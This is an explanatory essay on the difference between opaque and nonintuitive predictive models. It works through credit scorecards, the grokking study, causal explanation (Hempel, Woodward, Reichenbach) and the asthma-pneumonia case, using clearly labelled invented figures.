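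The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read from the start. Critics usually reply that such models are less accurate. In Babic and Cohen's law school example, the straight-line rule misclassifies nine of 150 applicants and the network misclassifies six. This is weak evidence, because they made up the data. Also, if the two groups of applicants were spread out in the same way, a straight line would be the best possible boundary and the network's advantage would be luck. Babic and Cohen have a better case in medicine, where many devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration use models that nobody can interpret, perhaps because these models perform better on images and genetic data.

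Rudin's advice is more persuasive for loans. The features already have names, and a lender can train a readable model alongside the network and compare their errors. If the readable model is just as accurate, the lender has no good reason to use the network. If it is less accurate, the lender knows by how much, and someone can decide whether readability is worth the lost accuracy.

### A network that researchers took apart

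A few networks have proved easier to understand than they first appeared. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in training, it began to get the new ones right as well.

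The researchers found that the network represents each number as a set of angles, like the hands of several clocks running at different speeds. It combines the angles for the two numbers using standard trigonometric identities, then gives each possible answer a score. The score is highest where all the hands line up, which happens only at the correct sum. To check this explanation, the researchers removed parts of the computation. The network failed when they removed the few rotation speeds that the explanation relies on, and did slightly better than before when they removed the others.

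So even a network whose weights look meaningless can contain an algorithm that can be described in a paragraph. But the researchers knew the right answers and were studying a tiny network. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same sums because of differences in their design.

Large models have proved much harder to interpret. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps one of the company's language models took to produce its answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026, Afroogh and colleagues supported this kind of research but still described it as an attempt, and noted that an accurate account of a model's internal logic may itself be complex.

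The clock arithmetic was also an unusually easy case because, once the researchers had the algorithm, trigonometry fully explained why it gives the right answers. But if the lender's network also counted Monday applications as riskier, a perfect account of its algorithm would leave that pattern as unexplained as it is in Mara's table. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation", as their field uses the word, generally concerns how a model works and not how the world works.

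## Rules that are clear but seem to make no sense

Mara can follow the Monday row completely, but it still puzzles her, and it would puzzle her just as much if a network had learned it. Selbst and Barocas call a relationship like this nonintuitive, meaning that people can identify the statistical relationship behind the decision but can't find a sensible story that accounts for it.

They chose "nonintuitive" to distinguish it from two more common words. In their usage, an unintuitive result is one that people would not expect but easily understand once somebody explains it. The Monday row would be unintuitive if the lender confirmed that a comparison website sends it rejected borrowers on Sunday nights. A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expect, such as borrowers with several missed payments repaying more reliably than borrowers with none. A nonintuitive phenomenon is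 one "about which intuitive reasoning is not possible". Most people have no expectations about Monday borrowers, so the 12% default rate neither confirms nor contradicts anything they believe.

Social scientists say a measure has face validity if it seems credible because it fits what people already understand. The row for missed payments has face validity and the Monday row does not, although both are only correlations in the lender's records. Selbst and Barocas warn that the familiar causal stories behind a correlation's credibility may be wrong.

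### A scorecard that rewards people for moving

A real lender once used a stranger rule than the one about Mondays. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, described a scorecard that gave applicants these points for the time they had spent at their present address:

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
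| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 3 years 6 months to 7 years 5 months | under 39 |
| From 7 years 6 months | back to 39 or more |

Suppose three applicants each have 165 points from the rest of the card, and the lender requires 195 (both numbers are invented). Ana moved in four months ago, so she gets 39 points, for a total of 204. Ben has lived at his address for a year and gets 30, for a total of exactly 195. Carla has lived at hers for three years and gets 27, for a total of 192, so the lender refuses her.

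Carla would have to stay for another four and a half years to earn 39 points for her address. If she moved house next week, she would get them immediately. If Ana stays where she is and nothing else about her changes, in 14 months she will have 192 points, and the lender will refuse her too.

A reader can work all this out from the table, but nothing in it explains why people who have just moved would be better borrowers than people who have been settled for three years, or why the advantage would shrink after six months.

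Selbst and Barocas cite the card, which is nonlinear, nonmonotonic, discontinuous and multidimensional, as an example of complexity. They argue that a simple explanation of such rules would leave something out, and a full one would probably overwhelm the applicant. That may be true of the whole card, but the part about residence has only a few rows. Because the points go up and down, people can't guess one row from the others, but they can still look up the right one. If the points went 3, 4, 11, 12 and 30 instead, the table would be just as long and nearly as hard to guess, but few people would ask why longer residence earned more.

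The card also shows that a rule can still baffle people who have mastered it. Rona-Tas comes close to this point in a history of credit scoring, *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* ("vaticination" means prophecy). According to Rona-Tas, critics of scoring point out that loan officers can explain a refusal in causal terms, which helps applicants change their behaviour. Even if a bank disclosed everything about its scoring, people would often lack the causal narrative they need to know what to do differently. Carla's case suggests a narrower version of the complaint. She knows exactly how to raise her score, but has no reason to think that hiring a removal van would make her more likely to repay.

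The lender didn't need modern machine learning to produce this rule. According to the Federal Reserve, most of the largest commercial banks, finance companies and credit card issuers in the United States used credit scoring by the end of the 1970s. Strange rules can appear whenever people let past records determine the points. Selbst and Barocas expect machine learning to make them more common, because its purpose is to find relationships that people would miss.

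### Stories that might explain the scorecard

Lenders had a reason to ask about time at an address. Scientific Marketer (2007), a blog about marketing analysis, lists it among the "stability indicators" that often make up a large part of a scorecard. If only stability mattered, the points should rise with every year, but they fall across the first three bands. The card is therefore counterintuitive, and it is also nonintuitive unless another explanation replaces the one about stability.

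One possible explanation is that people move for work. Banking Exchange's *Can address stability predict credit risk* reports data from the credit bureau TransUnion, in which people who had moved between metropolitan areas were significantly less risky than people who had only moved within one. Those with five addresses in five areas appeared to be even safer than people with a single address on file. According to the article, someone who relocates for a new job must at least be employed. Many of the newcomers on Taylor's card may have moved for work, but most of them would presumably still have the job after seven months, when the card takes nine points away.

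Another story concerns the records. Rona-Tas points out that a lender only learns how people repay if it gives them a loan. Its model therefore estimates

P(default | facts about the person, accepted)

when the lender wants to know

P(default | facts about the person, applied).

Suppose the lender's officers distrusted newcomers and accepted only 100 out of 1,000, choosing those who made a good impression at an interview, but nobody wrote those impressions down. Four of the 100 defaulted. The officers also accepted 700 out of 1,000 settled applicants, of whom 56 defaulted. In the records, newcomers default at a rate of 4% and settled people at 8%, so a statistical program would give newcomers more points. Perhaps 180 of the 900 rejected newcomers would have defaulted, but they never received loans, so the records don't include their defaults. If the lender then used the card without the interviews,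 it would start accepting the kind of newcomers its officers had been right to refuse.

This explanation fits the first band better than the one about jobs does, but it is still a guess, because nobody has checked the lender's files. The lender could have tested it by accepting a random sample of newcomers for a while. Rona-Tas notes that such tests are expensive and may still be inconclusive, because different people apply when they know that a lender isn't screening anyone.

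### Fruit, browsers and skin cancer

The guesses about Taylor's card raise a problem for the definition. If people can't reason intuitively about a nonintuitive relationship, they shouldn't be able to suggest an explanation for it, but they nearly always can. Selbst and Barocas themselves write that people can't resist speculating about hidden variables and mechanisms when they meet something unexplained.

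The legal scholar Paul Ohm predicted an "age of the impossible-to-understand reason", in which marketers would know which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they usually eat for breakfast. Suppose a shop finds that banana eaters buy trainers and grape eaters buy sandals. Anyone can apply this rule, but nobody would notice if the shop had accidentally swapped the shoes, because neither version seems to make sense.

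A useful test is to reverse the finding and see whether it becomes harder to believe. The rule about missed payments becomes absurd when reversed, but the rule about fruit is just as believable, so people's intuitions weren't supporting it.

Ohm's other example is a less clear case of a rule that seems to make no sense. He imagined police who can use people's hair, or how far apart they walk, to tell which group in a park is most likely to cause trouble. Many people already have opinions about what troublemakers' hair looks like, so they might find a rule based on hair intuitive, but that wouldn't count in its favour.

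The legal scholar Pauline Kim cites a study that found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim thought that either some unobserved variable explained this or it was "entirely coincidental". The chief analytics officer of the company involved offered an explanation in a radio interview. He said that someone who takes the time to install Firefox is an informed consumer who has made an active choice.

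He could have given an equally reasonable explanation for the opposite finding. If the people who kept the browser they were given had stayed longer, he could have said that they were content with what they had and didn't look for other jobs. An employer who screened applicants by browser would have a clear rule and several possible explanations for it, but none that showed why the actual result was more likely than its opposite. If somebody then measured how readily employees make active choices and found that this explained the difference, the relationship would still be unintuitive but no longer unexplained.

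So a relationship can be "nonintuitive" even when people have a story for it. It makes more sense to use the term for relationships where intuition gives people no good grounds for preferring one story to another. This is stricter than the way Selbst and Barocas sometimes apply the idea. They describe an image model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and they think the example is compelling partly because people can easily say why wolves and snow go together. But they admit in a note that, while writing, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

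Their example about skin cancer is a variation on a real case. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. The explanation was that patients with asthma went to hospital earlier and received faster and more focused treatment.

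Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model had depended on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead. They don't specify whether the diagnosis raises or lowers the predicted risk, but the example works either way. They argue that it would be wrong to dismiss the relationship as an artefact of the data, although even an expert could not tell an intuitive story that fits it. The claim about experts is too strong. A doctor could suggest that people with skin cancer have regular check-ups, so somebody notices their pneumonia early, which would lower the risk, or that cancer treatment weakens them, which would raise it. But before seeing the data, a doctor would have little reason to favour either explanation.

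### Strange features and complex models

Nonintuitiveness and inscrutability can occur together or separately, which gives four combinations:

| | People can follow the model | The model is too complex to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect the features to matter** | Mara's table without the Monday row | A network that combines payment history, income and debts in millions of ways |
| **Nobody can say why the features should matter** | A rule that refuses everyone who files on a Monday | A network that predicts how long people will stay in a job from thousands of details about their browsers |

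Simplifying a model can make its rules clear, but it doesn't make its features any more sensible. Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with the work of Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, who built readable models to predict whether offenders would commit further crimes. The researchers used only features with an intuitive relationship to reoffending. If they had started with strange features, the same methods might have produced a model that was easy to inspect but made no sense to anyone.

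Taylor's card doesn't fit neatly into either row. Lenders expect length of residence to matter, so a lender that approved features by name would have accepted it. Only the points are strange. People therefore need to judge the whole relationship, including which way it runs and where it changes direction, and not just whether the feature's name is familiar.

That also helps with the harder question of whether the two properties are independent. Selbst and Barocas separate them, but also write that there can be "nothing intuitive about a model that resists all interrogation". Taken literally, this seems to leave the top right cell empty, because a network nobody can follow could never be intuitive, however ordinary its features.

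Some networks do fit this cell, but it describes them less fully than it appears to. People who look at such a network know its inputs and find nothing odd among them, but they don't know what the network does with them. A network trained on Caruana's hospital data could have learned the same relationship between asthma and survival, and a reader who saw "asthma" among the inputs would have found nothing unusual. Nobody can call the relationship intuitive or nonintuitive until somebody finds out how the network uses the feature. The network's complexity prevents people from making that judgment, but it doesn't determine what they would conclude if they could.

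Testing reveals something about nearly all models. The network behind Tomas's refusal is too complex to follow, but the eight predictions for him and his altered versions show that a missed payment raised the predicted risk in every combination of the other two facts. That effect is intuitive, but the predictions show it only for people who match Tomas in everything else. The network might follow any pattern for other people.

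Still, the two problems probably occur together more often than they would by chance. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that simple models are easier to reason about intuitively. When features interact, each can make sense on its own while their combined effect has no obvious meaning. Most people could explain why a recent move or a person's income might matter to a lender, but far fewer could explain why a move should count against people with middling incomes and in favour of everyone else. A model with many features may contain thousands of such combinations.

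### Whether an explanation will turn up

A sceptic could say that "nonintuitive" just means "not explained yet". The relationship between asthma and survival had an explanation, and perhaps somebody will find one for the Monday loans. If so, the lender needs to do more research, and the rule is not opaque in any special way.

The sceptic is right that a nonintuitive relationship can later come to make sense. But an explanation in five years would come too late for Mara, who needs the money now. The lender may also produce unexplained relationships faster than anyone can explain them. A model with three thousand features can contain far more of them than a research department could study, and each retraining can add new ones.

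There may also be nothing to find. Suppose a lender tries out 1,000 features that have no connection with default, using a statistical test that wrongly passes a useless feature one time in twenty. About 50 of them will pass on the training records, and two or three of those will pass again on the records that the lender kept back. A researcher who set out to explain the survivors would be looking for causes of a coincidence. (This is not what happened with Mondays. The gap between 12% and 6% is more than seven times the typical chance difference between groups of that size.)

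Even a true explanation might not make a relationship intuitive. Selbst and Barocas point out that careful experiments can uncover causal relationships as elaborate and unexpected as any correlation that machine learning finds in old records. A person's behavior may depend on mood, sleep, food, rational choice and many other things. After years of work, the lender might learn that Monday borrowers default more often because of eleven small influences, including paydays, shift patterns and competitors' opening hours, none of which matters much without the others. The lender would then know why the relationship holds, but Mara could read and accept the whole explanation and still find the Monday row no more natural than before.

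### Whether the problem lies with the observer

One could also object that nothing in the lender's table is strange in itself. The Monday row puzzles Mara, but it might not puzzle a debt collector who has dealt with Monday borrowers for twenty years. If so, nonintuitiveness is a property of a model's readers rather than of the model.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli similarly defines interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems or their operations. It seems right to treat nonintuitiveness in much the same way, as a mismatch between a relationship and what people know. The mismatch is still real, just as a network of fifty million weights is still hard to follow even though inscrutability also depends on people.

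The objection does show that it matters whose intuition counts. If it were enough for one applicant to be puzzled, nonintuitiveness would often be no more than missing expertise. A patient may have no idea why a blood test for kidney function should affect her dose of an antibiotic, but her doctor can explain that the kidneys clear the drug. That explanation requires medical knowledge, not expertise in programming or statistics. The Monday row is different because the lender has asked everyone who knows about borrowers, and none of them can account for it. It is best to keep the word "nonintuitive" for relationships that even the best-informed people available cannot explain, as Selbst and Barocas do when they imagine an expert who cannot explain the link with skin cancer.

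Experts can be as quick as anyone else to explain a result they have just seen, so a lender that wants to know what its experts understand has to ask them beforehand. It could ask ten experienced loan officers, separately, whether people who apply on a Monday default more or less often than others. If all ten answered correctly, they would probably know something, because ten people guessing at random would all be right only about once in a thousand tries. If they split evenly, the relationship would be nonintuitive to them, even if they could explain it fluently afterwards.

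The officers might also agree and be wrong. Most of them would presumably give more points to a tenant of three years than to a newcomer, but Taylor's card gives the newcomer 12 points more. They would then have to decide whether they or the card was wrong about tenants, and their intuition would be a poor guide because it is what the card contradicts.

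## What a causal explanation adds to a correlation

To settle whether the loan officers or Taylor's card was wrong about tenants, someone would have to find out why newcomers repaid. The card's continued accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a predictor can be reliable without explaining anything. The standard example is a barometer. A storm often follows a fall in its mercury because a drop in air pressure causes both. Forcing the mercury down by hand wouldn't change the weather, and if the pressure fell while the mercury was stuck, a storm would be just as likely.

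Near the start of *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel writes that one practical aim of science is to foresee changes in the world and, where possible, control them. A barometer is enough for a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour, because it helps predict the weather, but it doesn't help anyone control it.

### Explanation as prediction after the event

Hempel nevertheless held that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On his account, people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular facts:

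laws + particular facts ⟹ the event

In Hempel's theory, we explain an event by deriving it from laws and facts. For example, water freezes below 0°C and the water in the pipe was at −5°C, so it froze. The same reasoning is a prediction if done the evening before and an explanation if done the next morning. Hempel had another version for laws that hold only with some probability, in which the laws and facts must make the event very likely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, his theory concerns only logical form and leaves out any physical connection between the event and the facts meant to explain it.

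The barometer shows why that matters. If falling mercury were always followed by a storm, anyone could derive the storm from the mercury, and the derivation would have the right form. Philosophers soon collected other cases. A ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun stands at 45 degrees, because

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

Given the sun's angle, one can calculate the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. The height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Similarly, no man who takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant, so one can derive that a particular man who takes them won't, but the pills aren't the reason.

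Michael Scriven gave the opposite kind of counterexample to Hempel's theory, an explanation that is a poor basis for prediction. Paresis, a disease of the brain, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, so a doctor can apparently explain a case by pointing to the patient's syphilis. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted the case. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it.

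He was more cautious about cases like the barometer. He argued that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. His example was the white spots that appear inside people's cheeks shortly before they come down with measles. He suggested that people may hesitate to call the spots an explanation because they doubt that measles always follows. That doubt doesn't fully account for the hesitation, because even if measles always followed the spots, the virus would still be what causes the rash.

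### What would change if someone intervened

James Woodward's theory of explanation deals with these cases. According to the summary in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022), one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, goes together with a change in the second or in its probability. Moving the mercury doesn't affect the chance of a storm. Sawing the flagpole in half shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the height of the pole. If the man stops taking the pills, he still won't become pregnant.

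Critics object that Woodward's theory is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. But Woodward doesn't claim to define causes in terms of something simpler, and people can still use the theory to decide what evidence to look for. The theory also doesn't require a full account of how something works. In Vaassen's example, people can know that turning a volume switch makes the music louder without knowing how the switch is connected to the loudspeaker.

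### The common cause principle

Nobody can change the air pressure over a whole region to see whether a storm follows, so people often have to infer causes from records. Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for doing this in *The Direction of Time*, published after his death in 1956. It applies when two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

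Reichenbach claimed that in such a case A causes B, B causes A, or both have a common cause C that comes before them. If C is a common cause, it must meet four conditions (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations mean that once someone knows whether C occurred, learning whether A occurred doesn't help them predict B. Reichenbach says that C "screens off" A from B. The two inequalities mean that C makes both A and B more likely. Together, the four conditions imply the original correlation, which is why C can explain it.

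The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. The food is bad on 10% of nights. When it is, each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill, and otherwise a 10% chance. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3% (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01). The principle explains this pattern but doesn't establish whether the food was bad on any particular night. When both actors are ill, the chance that it was bad is about 88%.

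The Monday loans could work in the same way. Suppose the earlier guess about the comparison website was right, so that many Monday borrowers are people whom other lenders have just refused. The lender's 8,000 training loans might then divide up like this:

| | Filed on a Monday | Filed on another day |
|---|---|---|
| Came through the website | 420 loans, 105 defaults (25%) | 340 loans, 85 defaults (25%) |
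| Did not | 780 loans, 39 defaults (5%) | 6,460 loans, 323 defaults (5%) |
| All | 1,200 loans, 144 defaults (12%) | 6,800 loans, 408 defaults (6%) |

The bottom row repeats the earlier 12% and 6%, but the day makes no difference in the other rows. A lender that knew this could replace the question about the day with one about the website. If it gave the ten points to everyone who had not come through the site, Mara would score 70 and get her loan. The lender could also foresee when the old rule would fail. If the website moved its advertising to Wednesday nights, Monday borrowers would no longer be unusually risky, but a lender that knew only the correlation would keep taking points from them.

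### Seeing and doing

Statisticians use different notation for observing that someone filed on a Monday and for making her file on a Monday. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) distinguishes P(Y | X), the probability of Y when one observes X, from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone sets X regardless of what would normally cause it.

In the website example, P(default | Monday) is 12%. To find P(default | do(Monday)), imagine that the lender assigned filing days at random. Website customers make up 760 of the 8,000 borrowers, or 9.5%, and would now make up about the same share on every day. So

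P(default | do(Monday)) = 0.095 × 25% + 0.905 × 5% = 6.9%

The answer for Tuesday would be the same, so waiting a day would not make anyone a safer borrower.

Suppose instead that the lender's staff have a backlog on Mondays and set up the direct debits late, so borrowers miss their first payment and some never catch up. Then P(default | do(Monday)) would be 12%, and waiting would help. If the lender recorded only filing days and defaults, its files could look the same in both cases. Fokoué stresses that the difficulty is mathematical and does not depend on the amount of data. Observations alone cannot, in general, answer questions about interventions. People also need assumptions about what causes what, or an experiment.

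Fokoué then argues, too strongly, that any predictor that relies on noncausal features will fail when conditions change. The barometer works in many cities and in many kinds of weather without causing the weather. The proof classes a feature as causal if its relationship with the outcome never varies, so the result depends on which changes of conditions one includes. The mercury keeps predicting storms if those changes include only ordinary weather, but not if they include somebody tampering with the barometers.

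### Sea levels and bread prices

The best-known objection to Reichenbach's principle comes from Elliott Sober, who argues in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) that any two quantities that both keep rising will be correlated, even if nothing connects them. The sea has risen in Venice and bread has become more expensive in Britain, so years with high water tend to have high bread prices. The two have risen for separate reasons, and Sober writes, in a passage quoted in San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, that nobody feels driven to look for a common cause.

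Suppose the sea level and the price of bread both rose steadily for a hundred years. Both were above their middle levels in the last fifty years. If someone treats these frequencies as probabilities, P(high water) and P(high price) are both 0.5, but P(both) is also 0.5, twice the 0.25 that Reichenbach's formula would give for unrelated events.

One reply is that the frequencies aren't probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can estimate the share of black balls in an urn by drawing balls because each draw is independent of the last. Sea levels in successive years aren't independent, since each is usually close to the one before. On this view, there is a correlation in the sample but no probabilistic correlation for the principle to explain. However, the same reasoning could exclude the theatre troupe. An actor who is ill on Tuesday is likely to be ill on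 Wednesday too, so those nights aren't independent either, and the principle might no longer apply to the examples that made it attractive.

Another reply is to remove the trends before looking for a correlation, by checking whether the price of bread rose unusually fast in years when the sea level did. If it didn't, the correlation was only between two trends. Sober thinks attempts to save the principle fail, although he grants that one of them suggests a weaker version that survives the Venice example. He rejects the weaker version too, using evolutionary biology, where species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because each evolved it separately.

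Sober seems right that the principle isn't a universal law. A lender can still use it as a guide if it checks for trends. If people had gradually started to file more applications on Mondays while a recession was pushing up defaults, Monday filing and default would be correlated over the whole period. The lender could check for this by comparing Monday loans with other loans from the same month.

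### Where a correlation can come from

Reichenbach's three possibilities leave out selection, which the last section illustrated with the newcomers on Taylor's card, and chance. For the Monday loans, the full list looks like this:

| Source | What it would mean here | Would Mara be a safer borrower if she waited until Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Monday backlog delays direct debits | Yes |
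| Reverse cause | Defaulting makes people file on a Monday (impossible, since they file first) | No |
| Common cause | Being refused elsewhere leads people to the website and also signals money trouble that leads to default | No |
| Selection | Staff are too busy to interview applicants on Mondays | No |
| Chance | Monday borrowers happened to do badly | No |

In the row on selection, the applicants are equally risky every day. Suppose 1,000 people apply on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday, and 120 in each group would default. On Monday the staff accept everyone, and 12% default. On Tuesday they interview everyone and turn away 64 of the 120 who would default, which leaves 56 defaults among 936 loans, or 6%. The day and the applicant's reliability both affect who gets a loan, so they become correlated among people who got one. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models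 for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) describes the general pattern, called a collider, in which two independent causes can appear related when someone looks only at cases with a particular shared effect.

Events can also be correlated because they overlap. A lender that recorded missed payments over the past year and over the past two years would find the two measures strongly correlated, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

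The list helps separate three situations that the word "unexplained" can describe. Some relationships are not yet explained but have a source that somebody could find, for example by asking borrowers how they heard of the lender. Others have a source that people may be unable to find, perhaps because nobody kept the records that would reveal it or because the necessary experiment would be unethical. The rest are due to chance or to two separate trends, so there is no hidden connection to find. Fresh data can show that a pattern was probably due to chance, which is what the lender tested for with the 2,000 loans it kept back. No similar test can show that an explanation is out of reach, because research that has failed for five years could still succeed in the sixth.

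A graph of the risk of dying from pneumonia by age may show more than one of these. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a readable model on hospital records and found small jumps in risk at 67 and 86, and a drop above 100. They suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor. The jump at 86 could arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact of the model. They propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. They think the drop above 100 probably isn't real, because the records include very few people that old.

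### Asthma and pneumonia

The same work contains the asthma case mentioned earlier. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

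The pattern was real. The faster and more focused treatment behind it usually meant going straight into intensive care.

Suppose that, without treatment, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of those without asthma. Intensive care cuts the risk for patients with asthma by 70%, to 6%. Patients without asthma don't receive it, so their risk stays at 10%. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict death rates of 6% and 10%. Testing it on patients whose records were not used in training won't reveal any problem, because those with asthma also received intensive care.

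An accountant could safely use this model to estimate next year's deaths, as long as the hospital kept treating patients the same way. But suppose the hospital used it to decide whom to treat, and sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All 1,000 patients with asthma would go home without intensive care, and 200 of them would die instead of 60. In the notation used above, the model estimated P(death | asthma), which is 6%, while the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)), which is 20%.

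The new deaths would then enter the records. A model retrained on those records would rate asthma as dangerous, and the hospital would start admitting these patients again. Their risk would fall back to 6%, and the next retrained model could again recommend sending them home.

In the actual project, the researchers noticed the rule and did not deploy the neural networks. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive care and therefore look safe to send home. Their own readable model, trained on 9,847 patients, showed the same asthma pattern. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar explanation.

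To repair such a model, Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the effect of asthma or using experts' knowledge to make asthma raise the predicted risk. With the invented figures, removing the effect would give patients with asthma roughly the same prediction as everyone else, about 10%, which is half their untreated risk. Correcting the prediction to 20% requires knowing how much intensive care helps. The hospital's records contain few untreated patients with asthma, and withholding care from some patients to find out would be unethical.

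### Whether people need to see inside the model

Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew about asthma, and nothing else in the model would have revealed the danger. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues more generally that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She thinks the model's complexity matters much less.

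Sullivan compares two neural networks whose workings are similarly hard to understand. One classifies photographs of skin lesions, and doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers linked the result to hormones before birth, but photographs also record grooming and camera angle, and there is no comparable evidence for the hormonal explanation. She therefore thinks the skin network can help people understand its subject, while the face network can't.

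Mara's table supports part of this. She can see the whole table equally well, but seeing inside the model doesn't explain the relationships in it. There is evidence from outside the model about why people who have missed payments miss more of them, but no such evidence about Mondays.

In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan's claim depends on what one means by understanding. They accept that an opaque network can help people gain some grasp of a subject, but they consider this a modest result. They argue that to explain why something happens, people also need to understand the network.

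The pneumonia project suggests a more practical objection, which is that people can't collect evidence for a link until they know the model relies on it. Doctors could check the asthma rule because a readable method had displayed it, but the neural networks might have contained other rules that nobody thought to check. Sullivan accepts that people need some general knowledge of how a model works, but a general description of the networks would not have included asthma.

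Duede thinks the answer depends on how people use the output. Scientists can use an opaque network to decide what to investigate, as the mathematicians did with knots, because they will justify the result by other means. If they treat the output itself as a finding, or base a high-stakes decision on it, the network's opacity becomes a problem. The lender and the hospital base high-stakes decisions on the output, so they have reason to want both a model they can read and evidence about the world.

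### Causes of the decision and causes of the default

The term "causal explanation" can also be ambiguous. Vaassen defines a system as transparent to a person to the extent that she can grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. By this definition, Mara's table is highly transparent. Filing on a Monday caused her refusal in Woodward's sense, because the lender would have accepted her if she had changed only the day. This doesn't show that filing on a Monday causes anyone to default.

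Vaassen wants people to know what affects a decision so that they can plan their lives around it, and for that purpose they need to know the causes of the decision. Those causes can be a very poor guide to anything else. In the invented hospital, having asthma causes the model to predict a lower risk, even though it raises the patient's actual risk.

A model that people can read completely may still mislead them about what to change. Suppose the lender offers a budgeting course before lending to anyone, and the course reduces the share of people who miss a bill from 40% to 20%. Whether or not they take the course, 20% of people who miss a bill later default on their loan, compared with 5% of the others. The course therefore reduces the default rate from 11% (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%) to 8% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%).

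A model trained on both features would give the course no weight, because the course adds nothing to the prediction once missed bills are included. If a manager changed only "no course" to "course", the predicted risk would stay the same, and she might cancel a course that works. Zapata Gonzalez warns against this kind of what-if question. The remedy is to draw a graph of what causes what, train a readable model for each step, and pass every change along the arrows. The manager would first predict how the course affects missed bills, and then how missed bills affect default. Zapata Gonzalez concedes that nobody can confirm that such a graph is exactly right, but argues that it at least makes the assumptions visible.

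### True causes that still seem strange

Suppose the lender runs the experiment and assigns filing days at random. The people assigned to Monday default twice as often as the others, and repeated trials confirm the result. The lender now knows that the day affects default, and it can truthfully tell Mara that waiting until Tuesday would make her a safer borrower. It has the knowledge of interventions that Woodward's theory requires, but it still doesn't know how the day affects default, and Mara would probably find the rule even stranger. Medicine is often in this position. Vaassen cites Alex John London's observation that common treatments may work through mechanisms that neither doctors nor researchers fully understand.

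A fuller causal account doesn't always make a correlation more intuitive. Many English words that begin with f have Spanish counterparts that begin with p, such as "father" and "padre". Both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European, in which one original consonant became f in one branch and p in the other. Most people find this easy to accept because the words look related. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a recognised correspondence between "du" in Latin and "erk" in Armenian, as in "duo" and "erku", the words for two. Common descent explains this too, though the two sounds have no obvious resemblance.

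## Patterns that were found before anyone could explain them

The Monday loans example is invented, but researchers have found real patterns that puzzled experts. In four well-documented cases, a neural network learned to predict something from images in which people had seen no sign of it. Researchers then tried to work out what each network had detected, with very uneven success.

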